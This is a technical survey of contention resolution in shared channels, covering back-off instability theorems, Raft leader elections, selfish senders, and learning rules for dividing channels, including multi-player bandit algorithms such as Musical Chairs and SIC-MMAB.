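The usual theoretical model has no queues and no limit on the number of senders. A random number of new messages arrives in each step, with an average of $\lambda$, and each belongs to a different sender. A message that has collided $k$ times is sent with probability $p_k$ in each step. For binary exponential back-off, $p_k = 2^{-k}$. The protocol is stable if a system that starts empty takes a finite time, on average, to become empty again.

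In 1987 David Aldous proved that binary exponential back-off is unstable at every positive arrival rate. In outline, his proof supposes that the channel is so crowded that nothing gets through for a long time. Messages join the group with $k$ collisions at rate $\lambda$, and each leaves it with probability $2^{-k}$ per step, so the group levels off at about $\lambda 2^k$ messages. Together these make about $\lambda$ attempts per step, whatever the value of $k$. The group takes roughly $2^k$ steps to fill, so after $t$ steps about $\log_2 t$ groups are full, and together they make about $\lambda \log_2 t$ attempts per step. This rate keeps growing, so the jam sustains itself.

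At low arrival rates, such a jam needs a very unlikely start. With $\lambda = 0.1$, successes fall below arrivals only when there are more than about 3.6 attempts per step, which takes about 36 full groups. By this rough estimate, the channel would have to stay blocked for some 70 billion steps before the jam could sustain itself. That will eventually happen in a system that runs forever, but the theorem doesn't imply that a lightly used network will fail in practice.

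Aldous conjectured that every other back-off protocol is unstable too. Protocols that back off more slowly are worse. With a fixed retry probability, as in slotted ALOHA, or with $p_k = k^{-c}$ for a constant $c$, only finitely many messages ever get through. The hard cases were irregular sequences of probabilities. For example, alternating ever longer stretches of constant and exponential retry rates can make the system go almost silent infinitely often, so Aldous's ever-growing noise never builds up.

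Before 2022, theorists knew that every back-off protocol is unstable at arrival rates of 0.42 or more. *Instability of backoff protocols with arbitrary arrival rates* (2022) extended this to all positive rates, except for a narrow class of protocols. Goldberg and Lapinskas (2026), in *The Instability of all Backoff Protocols*, proved the full conjecture that every back-off protocol is unstable at every positive arrival rate.

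Ethernet avoids the theorem because it breaks two of the model's assumptions. It discards a packet after 16 collisions, which makes any back-off protocol stable but loses messages. It also has at most 1,024 stations, each with a queue, and only the packet at the head of each queue competes for the channel. In 1996 Håstad, Leighton and Rogoff showed that queues can reverse the ranking of protocols. With enough stations, binary exponential back-off is unstable at total arrival rates above one half, while polynomial back-off, which fails badly without queues, is stable at any total rate below 1. Goldberg and Lapinskas think polynomial back-off deserves wider use.

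### What senders can hear

In a back-off protocol, a sender learns only whether its own messages got through. With full collision detection, senders can also listen while others transmit and tell silence, a success and a collision apart. A sender can lower its sending rate after a collision and raise it after silence, as several algorithms cited in *Tight Trade-off in Contention Resolution without Collision Detection* (2021) do. These algorithms do much better than back-off protocols and achieve constant throughput, meaning that the share of successful steps stays above some fixed level however many senders there are.

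For a long time it was unclear whether senders could manage this if they heard successes but couldn't tell a collision from silence. *Contention Resolution Without Collision Detection* (2020) proves that they can, even when an adversary chooses when senders arrive. If the adversary can also jam the channel, no algorithm without collision detection can reliably deliver even one message in time proportional to the number of senders.

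Senders that receive only acknowledgements are more severely restricted, but a shared clock makes up for much of this. *Contention Resolution, With and Without a Global Clock* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies $n$ senders that wake up at times chosen by an adversary. If each sender knows only how long it has been awake, the longest wait is at least on the order of $n \log n/(\log\log n)^2$. If all senders can read the same clock, a new protocol reduces the longest wait to about $n \log\log n$, apart from smaller factors. The senders use the clock to raise and lower their retry rates together, cycling through corrections for different crowd sizes, so that the total number of attempts per step is regularly close to 1 whatever the size of the crowd. Cai and colleagues conjecture that a wait proportional to $n$ is possible.

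Bender and colleagues consider a harsher adversary, which decides at every step which players may take part. A player that sleeps through a step can neither send nor listen, so players observe very different parts of what happens. The only feedback their protocol needs is acknowledgements, but it also needs a shared clock and a shared string of random bits. At each step, the players use the shared bits to guess whether 1, 2, 4, 8 or some higher power of two of them are awake. Each then sends with a probability of about one over the guess. If the guess is within a factor of two of the truth, someone succeeds with probability at least 1/32. Since there are about $\log_2 n$ possible guesses, a good one comes up often enough for all the messages to get through in at most about $32\,n \log_2 n$ steps.

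The shared bits are the same for everyone, so they can't break the symmetry. They only set a common sending rate, and each player uses private randomness to decide whether to send. The shared bits still matter a great deal. Players with neither a shared clock nor shared bits can hardly do better than always sending with probability $1/n$, even with full collision detection. With both, no protocol can improve on the $n \log n$ growth, even if the players know everything that happened in earlier steps.

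Most of these results count a collision as one lost step. On many real channels a collision wastes more time than that, and *A Gentle Wakeup Call* (2025) describes the theory of collision costs as still in its early stages.

### Selfish senders

All these protocols depend on senders obeying the rules. Metcalfe and Boggs noted that a station could "usurp" the cable by not lengthening its retry delays as traffic grew, or by sending very large packets. They relied on low-level software in each station to prevent both.

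MacKenzie and Wicker began to analyse selfish ALOHA users as players in a game in 2001. In their model with perfect information, every sender knows how many others have packets waiting and chooses its transmission probability accordingly. The game always has an equilibrium, which can be used to calculate the arrival rates that a channel of selfish users can handle.

Real senders rarely know how many others are waiting. In *Slotted Aloha as a game with partial information*, Altman, El Azouzi and Jiménez (2004) assume they don't know, and let each sender choose a fixed retry probability. They compare the probability that is best for the group with the one that selfish senders settle on. They then add a cost for each retransmission, such as the battery power it uses, and show that the right cost raises the selfish senders' throughput to the group's best. This result is more encouraging than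 that of the one-round game, in which a positive cost prevents collapse but each agent's expected payoff stays at zero. However, the two results use different measures, because throughput doesn't subtract the senders' retransmission costs.

The later paper *Slotted Aloha with priorities and random power* (Altman, Barman and colleagues, 2005) changes the collision rule. Senders transmit at random power levels, so the strongest of several overlapping packets may survive instead of all of them being lost. This improves average performance considerably, and in some cases it removes the two-state behaviour in which a burst of traffic can tip a working channel into a jam.

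Wi-Fi stations also use exponential back-off, drawing their delays from a range called the contention window. Suppose a cheater always has packets to send and keeps its window fixed at $W$ possible delays, from 0 to $W-1$ slots. It waits $(W-1)/2$ slots on average before each transmission, so it transmits in a fraction $2/(W+1)$ of slots. With $W = 1$ it transmits in every slot, and two such cheaters block the channel for everyone, like two ALOHA users who always transmit. Canzian and colleagues studied the threat of jamming ALOHA users who exceed their allowance, and the same threat might deter these cheaters.

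Jamming may be unnecessary if senders care about something other than throughput. A temperature sensor, for example, mainly needs the receiver's latest reading to be recent. Engineers measure this by the age of information, which is the time since the latest received reading was taken. *A Game of Ages for Slotted ALOHA With Capture* (Badia, Zanella and Zorzi, 2024) builds on earlier findings that selfish senders with this goal can use a channel efficiently. This is probably because a sensor gains little from sending again right after a success, so it has less incentive to hold on to the channel.

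### Split votes in Raft

Random delays also settle contention for resources other than a channel. Companies use Raft, an algorithm published in 2014, to keep identical copies of a log on several servers, typically five. One server at a time should act as leader and pass new entries to the others. The contested resource is leadership, which several servers may try to take at once when a leader crashes.

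The leader regularly sends short messages, called heartbeats, to the other servers. A server that receives nothing from the leader for a certain time, its election timeout, assumes that the leader has failed. It then starts an election, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes. Each server votes for at most one candidate per election, and a candidate needs votes from more than half of all servers in the cluster, counting those that have crashed.

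Suppose the leader of a five-server cluster crashes. Four servers are left, and a candidate needs three votes. If two of them time out at the same moment, one may still get three votes, but they may also get two each, and then neither wins. If all four time out together, each votes for itself and nobody wins. Simultaneous candidates can therefore cancel each other out. After a split vote, the candidates time out again and start another election, and if their timeouts are equal, they can keep splitting the vote.

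Raft's designers first tried to choose between competing candidates by ranking the servers. A candidate that discovered a higher-ranking rival would withdraw. This caused subtle problems when the higher-ranking server then failed, because the lower-ranking one had to decide how soon to try again. After several adjustments, they switched to random timeouts. Each server picks a new election timeout at random for every election, from a fixed range such as 150 to 300 milliseconds. Usually one server times out well before the others, wins the election, and sends heartbeats that stop them from starting their own.

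The designers tested this by repeatedly crashing the leader of a five-server cluster. To provoke split votes, they had the leader send heartbeats to all the other servers just before each crash, so their timeouts started together. They also gave the servers logs of different lengths, which made some of them ineligible to lead.

| Range of election timeouts | Time without a leader |
|---|---|
| All exactly 150 ms | Consistently more than 10 seconds |
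| 150–155 ms | Median 287 ms |
| 150–200 ms | At most 513 ms in 1,000 trials |

Five milliseconds of randomness reduced the typical delay from over ten seconds to under a third of a second. Shorter timeouts reduced it further, and with a range of 12 to 24 milliseconds, the cluster had a new leader after 35 milliseconds on average. With timeouts below that range, leaders may not send heartbeats before other servers time out and start unnecessary elections, so the designers recommend 150 to 300 milliseconds.

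Unlike Ethernet stations, Raft servers don't lengthen their delays after each failure. A cluster has only a few servers, so a fixed range of delays can be wide enough from the start. Capture is also harmless here, because a cluster works best when one server remains leader as long as possible.

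## Agents that learn to divide channels among themselves

ALOHA terminals and Ethernet stations keep competing for the channel and colliding for as long as they have packets to send. Agents that share the same channels for a long time can do better by settling who uses which channel and sticking to it. In their paper on anti-coordination, Cigler and Faltings give a rule that lets identical agents do this without exchanging messages.

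In the channel allocation game, $N$ agents always have data to send over $C$ channels, where $C$ is no larger than $N$. The agents share the same time slots. If two or more transmit on the same channel in a slot, none of their messages gets through and each receives a penalty. An agent that transmits learns only whether it succeeded. An agent that stays silent can listen to one channel and learn whether it was free. The agents don't know $N$.

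### How an agent keeps, gives up and takes a channel

Every agent runs the same four steps:

1. At the start, pick one of the $C$ channels at random.
2. In each slot, an agent with a channel transmits on it. An agent without one listens to a random channel.
3. After a success, keep the channel. After a collision, give it up with probability $p$ and otherwise keep it.
4. After hearing a free channel, take it and transmit on it in the next slot.

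An agent that succeeds once on a channel never gives it up, and no other agent takes it, because silent agents take only channels that they have heard to be free. This requires silent agents to be able to listen. *Fair Dynamic Spectrum Access via Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the same collision rule, but its silent senders learn nothing about the channels, so they could not carry out step 4.

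With one channel, the proof of convergence depends only on $i$, the number of agents still asking for the channel. If $i = 1$, the process has converged. If $i$ is 2 or more, each agent keeps asking with probability $1-p$, so on average $i(1-p)$ agents ask in the next slot. If $i = 0$, all $N$ agents detect that the channel is free and ask for it in the next slot.

The number of agents asking shrinks on average by a factor of $1-p$ per slot, so it reaches 1 or 0 after about $(\log N)/p$ slots. The bad outcome is 0, when the last few agents all give up at once and the contest starts again. Cigler and Faltings prove by induction that a contest ends with exactly one agent with probability at least $1-p$, however many agents began it. The agents therefore need at most $1/(1-p)$ contests on average, and the expected time is of the order of

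$$\frac{\log N}{p(1-p)}.$$

Two agents with $p = 1/2$ make a good example. Let $E$ be the expected number of slots until only one of them is asking, starting from a slot in which both ask. After the collision, one agent gives up and the other stays with probability 1/2, and the contest is over. With probability 1/4 both stay and collide again. With probability 1/4 both give up, which costs one silent slot before both ask again. So

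$$E = 1 + \tfrac14 E + \tfrac14(1 + E),$$

which gives $E = 2.5$. The same calculation gives 5.6 slots for $p = 0.1$, because the agents are slow to give way, and 10.1 slots for $p = 0.9$, because they keep giving way together. Large groups don't take much longer. With $p = 1/2$, ten agents need about 4.9 slots and a thousand need about 14.

### Taking turns with an arbitrary signal

Once the agents have converged, every channel carries a message in every slot. But $C$ agents each keep a channel forever, and the other $N - C$ never get one. With ten agents and one channel, nine starve and the Jain index is 0.1.

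Cigler and Faltings also tried two general-purpose learning algorithms, one by Hart and Mas-Colell and one by Blum and Mansour. In both, agents shift towards actions that would have worked better in the past. These algorithms always reached an equally unfair division, and took longer.

The remedy is a signal that all agents can observe and that takes one of $K$ values in each slot. It can be a clock, noise on some radio frequency or the last digits of a share price. Cigler and Faltings call it "stupid" because it has nothing to do with the channels and contains no recommendation for any agent. Each agent keeps a table with one entry per signal value and runs the four steps separately for each entry. An agent might end up with channel 2 when the signal is 7 and with no channel when it is 8. Each signal value therefore has its own randomly chosen winners, and the agents learn on their own a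 correlated equilibrium like the one at the traffic light.

For each signal value, an agent wins a channel with probability $C/N$. The number of values it wins, $X$, therefore has a binomial distribution, with mean $KC/N$ and variance $K\frac{C}{N}\cdot\frac{N-C}{N}$. The Jain index for such a distribution is the squared mean divided by the mean of the square:

$$J = \frac{(\mathbb{E}[X])^2}{\mathbb{E}[X^2]} = \frac{CK}{CK + N - C}.$$

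For ten agents and one channel, the index is $K/(K+9)$. The table also gives the chance that a particular agent wins nothing, which is $0.9^K$.

| Signal values ($K$) | Jain index | Chance that an agent gets no turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 35% |
| 30 | 0.77 | 4% |
| 81 | 0.90 | 0.02% |

Ten signal values would be enough to give each of the ten agents a turn, but the winners are random, so about a third of the agents starve.

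More signal values also mean more to learn, because each entry in the table changes only when its value comes up. The proven bound on the expected time grows as $K \log K$, though in simulations the growth was closer to linear. With 64 agents and 32 channels, the agents converged in fewer than 1,400 slots for every $K$ up to 64. Convergence was slowest when there were as many channels as agents, probably because only one agent is left looking for the last free channel, and it listens to that channel in only one slot out of 64 on average.

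Wang and colleagues built the scheme into a real wireless network in 2011 and used the transmitted data itself as the signal. Cigler and Faltings report that the scheme carried two to three times as much traffic as slotted ALOHA.

A shared signal matters mainly when there aren't enough channels for every device. *Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision Information or Shared Randomness* (2026) studies devices that have no common signal and can't tell a collision from a bad channel. It proves that they can share channels almost as well as a central planner would, but the theorem covers only groups with fewer devices than channels.

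### Uneven back-off, late arrivals and restarts

An agent doesn't know its fair share, since it doesn't know $N$, but it does know how many signal values it is already using. Cigler and Faltings tested whether agents could use this to divide the channels more evenly. They compared four ways to decide who gives up after a collision:

- Constant: every agent gives up with the same probability.
- Linear: an agent that transmits for a fraction $x$ of the signal values gives up with probability $x$.
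- Exponential: the probability is $\mu^{1-x}$, for some $\mu$ between 0 and 1.
- Worst agent last: the colliding agent with the fewest signal values stays, and the others give up. This needs information that the agents don't have, so it serves as a benchmark.

The tests had half as many channels as agents and $K = 2\log_2 N$. Constant back-off was the least fair, though its index by the formula is still 0.93 for 128 agents. The benchmark's index was close to 1, and the linear and exponential rules were in between. The linear rule took about as long to converge as the constant one, while the exponential rule took much longer.

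Agents share channels less evenly when some join late. In another test with one channel, a quarter of the agents started together and the rest joined one at a time, each after the others had settled. "Greedy" newcomers began by transmitting for every signal value. Under constant back-off, the last quarter to join ended up with about 4.5 times the throughput of the first quarter.

If $p = 1/2$, when a newcomer challenges the holder of a signal value, each wins a third of the time. In the remaining third, both give up and all the agents compete for the value again. A greedy newcomer therefore takes at least a third of all the signal values, then loses most of them to agents who join later. By this reasoning, in large groups the last quarter of agents to join should get five times as much as the first quarter, which is close to the measured figure.

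"Polite" newcomers knew how many agents were present and tried each signal value with probability one over that number. The last quarter of agents to join got only about a fifth as much as the first quarter. A polite newcomer tries to claim exactly its fair share, but it has to compete for all of that share and wins only about a third.

Agents that restart and forget what they have learned do similar damage, and a larger $K$ makes it worse. In tests with 32 agents and one channel, each agent had some chance of restarting in every slot. With 32 signal values, throughput fell to 37 percent, the level of random access, when this chance was about 1 in 1,000. With 160 signal values, which divide the channel more fairly, a chance of about 1 in 10,000 was enough. The constant rule kept throughput higher than the linear one because it repairs the damage faster. Errors in what agents observe mattered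 less. Throughput held up until about 1 percent of the reports about channels were wrong, or until agents misread the signal about 10 percent of the time.

### Agents that refuse to give way

So far all the agents follow the rule, but each has a strong reason to break it. Suppose ten agents share one channel with 81 signal values, and one agent never gives up after a collision. With $p = 1/2$, the other nine have all given way after about 4.6 collisions on each signal value. The stubborn agent ends up with all 81 values, whereas it would average 8.1 if all ten followed the rule. Cigler and Faltings acknowledge the problem of this bully strategy and leave it to other work.

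Cigler's doctoral thesis, *Multi-Agent Learning for Resource Allocation Problems* (2013), looks for rules that selfish agents would choose to follow. The agents play forever, and a payoff loses a fraction $1-\delta$ of its value with each round of delay. They can see which channels were in use. They make requests at random until they have divided the channels, then follow a convention. Cigler sets the probability of making a request so that no agent can gain by changing its own probability.

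The simplest convention is the bourgeois one, in which agents keep the first allocation they reach. As with two agents, the fight to be a winner uses up all the expected gains, so the price of anonymity is infinite. This changes only if there are enough channels. With a collision cost of $c$, the number of channels must exceed

$$\frac{1}{1 - \left(\dfrac{c}{c + 1/(1-\delta)}\right)^{1/(N-1)}}.$$

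For ten agents, $c = 2$ and $\delta = 0.8$, this is 7.7, so the agents can expect to gain only if there are at least eight channels.

Cigler's market convention charges agents for each success, as in the paper on symmetric equilibria, and adds a signal that has $K$ values. The signal multiplies the number of turns on offer by $K$, and some authority sets the price so that every agent wants a turn at only one signal value. An agent that loses a turn can now expect to get one later, so it has less reason to compete for the current one.

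A case with two agents, one channel and two signal values shows how much this helps. If $\delta = 0.9$ and $c = 0.5$, the winner of the first contest gets a stream of turns worth 5.5 and the loser gets one worth 4.5. Each agent then asks with probability 0.59 during the contest and can expect 4.2. Their total is 8.4 out of a possible 10, so the price of anonymity is about 1.2. In Cigler's calculations for three and four agents with $\delta = 0.9$, the price of anonymity stayed below 2.5 for collision costs up to 5. With six agents and three channels, it reached the hundreds when agents cared little about later rounds. These figures leave out the payments, so agents would be worse off than this if the money left the group.

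Cigler compares four conventions:

| Convention | Fair once roles are settled | As efficient as possible | Selfish agents would follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learning rule with a signal | Nearly, with enough signal values | Yes | No |
| Keep the first allocation | No | No | Yes |
| Alternate (two agents, one resource) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pay for use | Yes | Unknown | Yes |

The market convention is hard to use in practice because agents have to calculate their probabilities numerically, and the number of equations grows exponentially with $K$. Cigler proves that agents can use a constant probability instead and lose very little if they are patient enough.

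### Courtesy backed by quotas

*Courtesy as a Means to Coordinate*, a 2019 paper by Danassis and Faltings, uses such a constant back-off probability as its rule of courtesy. The signal has $N/R$ possible values, rounded up, where $R$ is the number of resources, which gives just enough turns for every agent. A monitor at each resource limits each agent to one successful turn per cycle of the signal.

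Artificial money is one way to enforce the quota. Suppose each agent starts with 100 units and the first fee is 100. An agent that collides gets its whole fee back. When an agent succeeds, the monitor keeps 1 percent and returns 99, which is too little to pay the fee again in that cycle. The fee falls to 99 for the next cycle, so the agent can then afford another turn. By my arithmetic, an agent that sits out a cycle can afford two turns in the next one, so the money limits an agent's total turns but doesn't strictly hold it to one per cycle. The scheme also works only if the monitor can keep out agents that don't pay.

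With quotas, a stubborn agent can win a turn a little sooner but can't win more turns. A courteous agent reaches the same rate of one turn per cycle after a learning period of finite expected length. The more patient the agents are, the less this period matters. Danassis and Faltings prove that sufficiently patient agents gain at most about a fraction $\epsilon$ by abandoning courtesy, for any small $\epsilon$. Under heavy congestion, the back-off probability that minimises their bound on convergence time is $2-\sqrt2$, or about 0.59.

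The courteous agents converged more than a hundred times faster than bandit algorithms such as EXP3, which gives more weight to options that have worked well but keeps exploring the others. The courteous agents had a Jain index of 1 in every test, while EXP3's index fell from 0.5 with four agents to 0.06 with 256. The largest simulations had 16,384 agents.

The payoffs are less encouraging. A success was worth 1, a collision was worth −1, and each round's payoffs counted 1 percent less than the previous round's. The last column shows the average payoff agents would get if they shared the resources evenly from the start, without collisions.

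| Agents | Resources | Courtesy | EXP3 | Even split without collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 45.4 | −72.4 | 50 |
| 16 | 4 | 15.7 | −93.1 | 25 |
| 64 | 8 | −5.3 | −99.8 | 12.5 |
| 256 | 16 | −23.0 | −100.0 | 6.25 |

With 64 agents or more, an agent this impatient would do better never to ask for anything, and get 0, than to be courteous. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies only to agents that are patient enough, but it shows that agents in a large group need a lot of patience. Without discounting during an initial period long enough for the agents to learn, the average payoff with 64 agents rose to 502.5.

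### ALMA: backing off according to what there is to lose

All these schemes treat channels as equally good. But drivers looking for a charging station prefer some stations to others, and it makes sense for a driver with a good alternative to give way to one without. *Anytime Heuristic for Weighted Matching Through Altruism-Inspired Behavior* (Danassis, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings, 2019) presents an algorithm based on this idea, called ALMA. Each agent needs one resource, knows how much each resource is worth to it, and tries to get its favourite first. After a collision, it backs off with a probability that depends on its loss, the difference in value between this resource and the next one on its list. In the simplest version, with values between 0 and 1, this probability is one minus the loss, limited so that it never gets too close to 0 or 1. An agent that backs off checks the next resource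 on its list and takes it if it is free.

Suppose two drivers want the same station, which is worth 1 to both. Driver A's next choice is worth 0.9 and driver B's is worth 0.2, so A would lose 0.1 by switching and B would lose 0.8. After a collision, A backs off with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.2. The probability that A backs off and B stays is therefore $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$, while the probability that B backs off and A stays is $0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$. The driver who needs the station more usually gets it, although neither knows the other's preferences.

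The proven bound on convergence time grows with the logarithm of the number of agents and the square of the number of resources. But if each agent wants only a limited number of resources and each resource attracts a limited number of agents, the expected time for an agent to get a resource doesn't depend on the size of the whole system. These limits are realistic in a city, where drivers consider only nearby stations.

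Danassis and colleagues simulated vehicles and charging stations on a city map, with closer stations worth more. ALMA's total value was 1.9 to 12 percent below that of the best possible assignment. A greedy method, which takes agents in random order and gives each its favourite remaining resource, was 8 to 24 percent below. In simulations with up to 131,072 vehicles and as many stations, about 98 percent of vehicles got a station, most of them quickly. In a version with no fixed limit on the number of stations a vehicle considers, stopping after 32 steps reduced the total value by only about 1.25 percent.

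The remaining 2 percent would be about 2,600 vehicles in the largest simulation. In these cases, a vehicle that could have gone elsewhere has taken the only station within another's reach. The paper calls these cases "deadlocks", although the vehicles are not waiting for one another in a circle.

Danassis, Wiedemair and Faltings (2021), in *Improving Multi-agent Coordination by Learning to Estimate Contention*, trace part of ALMA's remaining loss to agents that count on alternatives they can't get. In one of their examples, three agents value three resources as follows:

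| | Resource 1 | Resource 2 | Resource 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

Agents 1 and 3 collide on resource 1. Agent 3 usually backs off because resource 2 is nearly as good for it, and it estimates its loss at only 0.1. But agent 2 has already taken resource 2, so agent 3 ends up with resource 3, which is worthless to it. The total value is 2, but it would have been 2.5 if agent 1 had backed off instead.

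The newer version, ALMA-Learning, repeats the game and has each agent keep two running averages for every resource. One is the value the agent finally obtains when it tries that resource first. If other agents often beat it there, this average falls and the agent starts with a different resource. The other is the loss it actually suffers when it fails to get the resource. With a learning rate of 0.5, agent 3's estimate of its loss would rise from 0.1 to 0.55 after one bad round and to 0.775 after two, so it would soon stop giving way.

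The tests used up to 1,024 resources and, in most cases, 512 or fewer rounds of training. The table shows the average shortfall from the best possible total value, at the problem size where that average was largest.

| Preferences | Greedy | ALMA | ALMA-Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer resources are worth more | 18.7% | 9.6% | 0.9% |
| All agents have similar preferences | 12.9% | 10.6% | 2.3% |
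| Each resource is worth either 0 or 1 | 14.7% | 16.9% | 0.4% |

The division also became fairer. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone gets the same, was 18 to 90 percent lower on average than with ALMA. Training determines only which resource each agent tries first. Agents with the same favourite can keep competing for it, and they win it in different rounds.

The algorithm can also serve as a way to negotiate inside a computer. Danassis and colleagues used it to schedule meetings, treating each meeting as an agent and each time slot as a resource. They took the lengths and sizes of the meetings from data on American companies and simulated the participants' preferences. With 100 participants and up to 100 meetings, the schedules were at most 1.4 percent worse than a commercial optimiser's. With up to 280 meetings, they were at most 8.8 percent below an upper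 limit on how good any schedule could be, so the shortfall from the best possible schedule may be smaller.

Both versions of ALMA depend on agents being honest about their alternatives. A driver who acts as if every other station were worthless will rarely back off, and the algorithm does not detect this. *Courtesy as a Means to Coordinate* points out that ALMA is meant for cooperative agents. Quotas wouldn't help much, because each agent already takes only one resource and agents compete for the better ones.

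Agents may not need to learn to spread out. *Acting on the Unseen* (2026) studies robots that choose among tasks without communicating. Only the first robot to select a task succeeds, and any others that pick it waste their effort. The paper's learning method earned 42 percent of the reward a central planner could achieve. In a follow-up test, each robot drew a private random offset once and kept it. At the most severe level of contention, this roughly doubled the reward and beat methods in which robots back off or look for a new place after colliding. Two robots with similar offsets can keep choosing the same tasks, but one of them still succeeds under this collision rule. If simultaneous requests cancelled each other, both would fail, so the robots would still need a way to change their choices after a collision.

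## Agents that must also learn which resources are worth having

The agents in the previous section either treated all channels as equally good or knew from the start what each one was worth to them. Radios that borrow unused channels don't have this knowledge. A channel's licence holder may transmit at any time, so a radio has to try the channel repeatedly to learn how often it is free. The survey by Boursier and Perchet describes a trial in Rennes, France, in which one device learned to choose among three channels of a real network. After only 129 transmissions, it got messages through at twice the rate of devices that chose at random. When several devices learn at once, they also collide with each other.

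The standard model of this situation is the multi-player bandit. In each of $T$ rounds, $M$ players simultaneously choose among $K$ options, where $M$ is no larger than $K$. Option $k$ gives a random reward between 0 and 1, and the players don't know its average, $\mu_k$. If two or more players choose the same option in the same round, those players all receive zero. The players cannot send each other messages.

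Researchers judge an algorithm by its regret, which is the expected loss compared with the best collision-free assignment. That assignment puts one player on each of the $M$ best options. If $\mu_{(1)}$ is the highest average, $\mu_{(2)}$ the second highest and so on, and player $j$ receives $r_j(t)$ in round $t$, then

$$R(T) = T\sum_{k=1}^{M}\mu_{(k)} \;-\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{M} r_j(t)\right].$$

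Suppose two players choose among options worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The best assignment earns 1.5 per round. If one player uses option 3 instead of option 2, regret grows by 0.4 per round, and if the two collide, it grows by the full 1.5. Even a single player cannot avoid regret that grows with the logarithm of $T$. If regret grows in proportion to $T$, the players never stop making the same mistakes.

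### Why copies of a good learner fail

A single player can do well with an algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound). In each round, the player adds a bonus to each option's average reward so far, then picks the option with the highest total. In round $t$, the bonus for an option tried $n$ times is $\sqrt{2\ln t/n}$, so rarely tried options get another chance.

Now give this algorithm to two players. Suppose each reward is either 0 or 1, and each player first tries every option twice without meeting the other. Both get the same results:

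| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True average | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Successes in two tries | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Both players have the right ranking, so both go to option 1. They collide, and each records a zero. This pushes option 1's total below option 2's, so both move to option 2, collide again, and return to option 1. Their records stay identical because every choice gives both of them a zero.

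Boursier and Perchet (2018) prove in *SIC-MMAB* that two options with different numbers of successes never have the same total. The options here have 2, 1 and 0 successes, and collisions add none. With exact arithmetic, there is therefore never a tie to break at random, and the players collide forever.

Identical records like these have a probability of about 6 percent in this example, but the problem can be much more common. Trinh and Combes (2021), in *A High Performance, Low Complexity Algorithm for Multi-Player Bandits Without Collision Sensing*, tested two players on two options worth 0.9 and 0.1, using a close relative of UCB. In almost 200 of 500 runs, regret grew in proportion to time. The other runs went well because once one player holds the better option, the other sees only zeros there and goes elsewhere.

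Their remedy is for each player to add to each total a small private random number that shrinks as $1/t$. In the same test, regret then stayed below 1,000 in every run, out of a possible 10,000. The randomised version also beat more elaborate algorithms in almost every other test. The main exception was when all the options were equally good. Trinh and Combes could not prove that the randomised version's regret always grows slowly.

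### Musical chairs

Rosenski, Shamir and Szlak (2015), in *Multi-Player Bandits*, have players learn first and settle afterwards. Their algorithm, Musical Chairs, assumes that players can tell a collision from an ordinary zero. It has three stages:

1. For a fixed number of rounds, choose options at random. Record the rewards from rounds without a collision, and count the collisions.
2. Use the number of collisions to estimate $M$.
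3. Choose at random among the $M$ best options until a round passes without a collision. Keep that option from then on.

In stage 1, a player avoids a collision if all $M-1$ others choose something else, which has probability $(1-1/K)^{M-1}$. If a fraction $q$ of its rounds pass without a collision, its estimate is therefore

$$M \approx 1 + \frac{\ln q}{\ln(1-1/K)}.$$

Suppose there are ten options and a player collides in 34 percent of rounds. The formula gives 4.9, which rounds to five players. The collision rate would be 27 percent with four players and 41 percent with six.

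In the channel allocation game, silent agents could listen for a free channel before taking it. Here a player without a seat has to try options blindly and may collide with a seated player. The seated player loses its reward for that round but keeps its seat, so it never has to search again.

With high probability, the expected regret is at most $T_0M + 2e^2M^2$, where $T_0$ is the length of stage 1. This bound doesn't grow with $T$, but it can be large. With five players, ten options and a gap of just over 0.1 between the fifth-best and sixth-best options, the formula for $T_0$ gives about 144,000 rounds for 95 percent confidence. Learning which options are good in stage 1 then contributes about 720,000 to the bound, while settling contributes only about 370. The players also need to know roughly how large the gap is to decide how long to explore.

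Hanawal and Darak (2018), in *Multi-Player Bandits*, reverse the order. Players first find distinct options at random, then all shift by one option per round, so they can test every option without colliding. Each player then tries to move to a better option. For example, a player on the fourth-best option tries the third-best for three rounds and moves there if it meets nobody. If it collides, it returns to its own option and stays there permanently. The players never need to estimate $M$, and Hanawal and Darak calculate that this reduces collisions by a factor of at least $12.5K$, or 125 with ten options.

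If players can come and go, Rosenski and colleagues have every player restart the Musical Chairs algorithm at fixed times on a shared clock. Regret over $T$ rounds then grows roughly as $\sqrt{xT}$, where $x$ is an upper bound on the number of arrivals and departures.

### Sending bits by colliding

In Musical Chairs each player learns the ranking alone, so the group tests poor options about $M$ times as often as a central planner would. Boursier and Perchet found a mistake in two published proofs that players without a planner cannot avoid this factor of $M$, as theorists had believed. Both proofs left out what players can learn from collisions.

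Their algorithm, SIC-MMAB, uses collisions as messages. Players first settle on distinct options through musical chairs. They then follow a fixed routine in which every pair collides at a time that depends on their starting positions. By counting these collisions, each player learns the number of players and its own rank. The ranks then determine who sends messages, who receives them and when.

The receiver stays on its own option. To send a 1, the sender moves to the receiver's option and causes a collision. To send a 0, the sender stays on its own. Suppose player A reports to player B that it has had five successes on option 3. A's own option is 1, B's is 2, and five in binary is 101.

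| Round | A chooses | B chooses | B observes | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Option 2 | Option 2 | Collision | 1 |
| 2 | Option 1 | Option 2 | No collision | 0 |
| 3 | Option 2 | Option 2 | Collision | 1 |

If options 1 and 2 are worth 0.9 and 0.6, the pair loses 3.0 in rewards because of the two collisions. In return, B can add A's results to its own instead of repeating the tests.

The players alternate between testing and reporting. In testing phase $p$, each player tries every remaining option $2^p$ times, in rotation and without collisions. After exchanging their results, they drop options that are clearly too poor and assign those that are clearly good enough. If an option is worse than the $M$th best by $\Delta$, it takes about $(\log T)/\Delta^2$ tests to reject it. Each test loses $\Delta$, so the total loss is about $(\log T)/\Delta$. Because the players pool their results,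 the group incurs this loss once rather than once per player.

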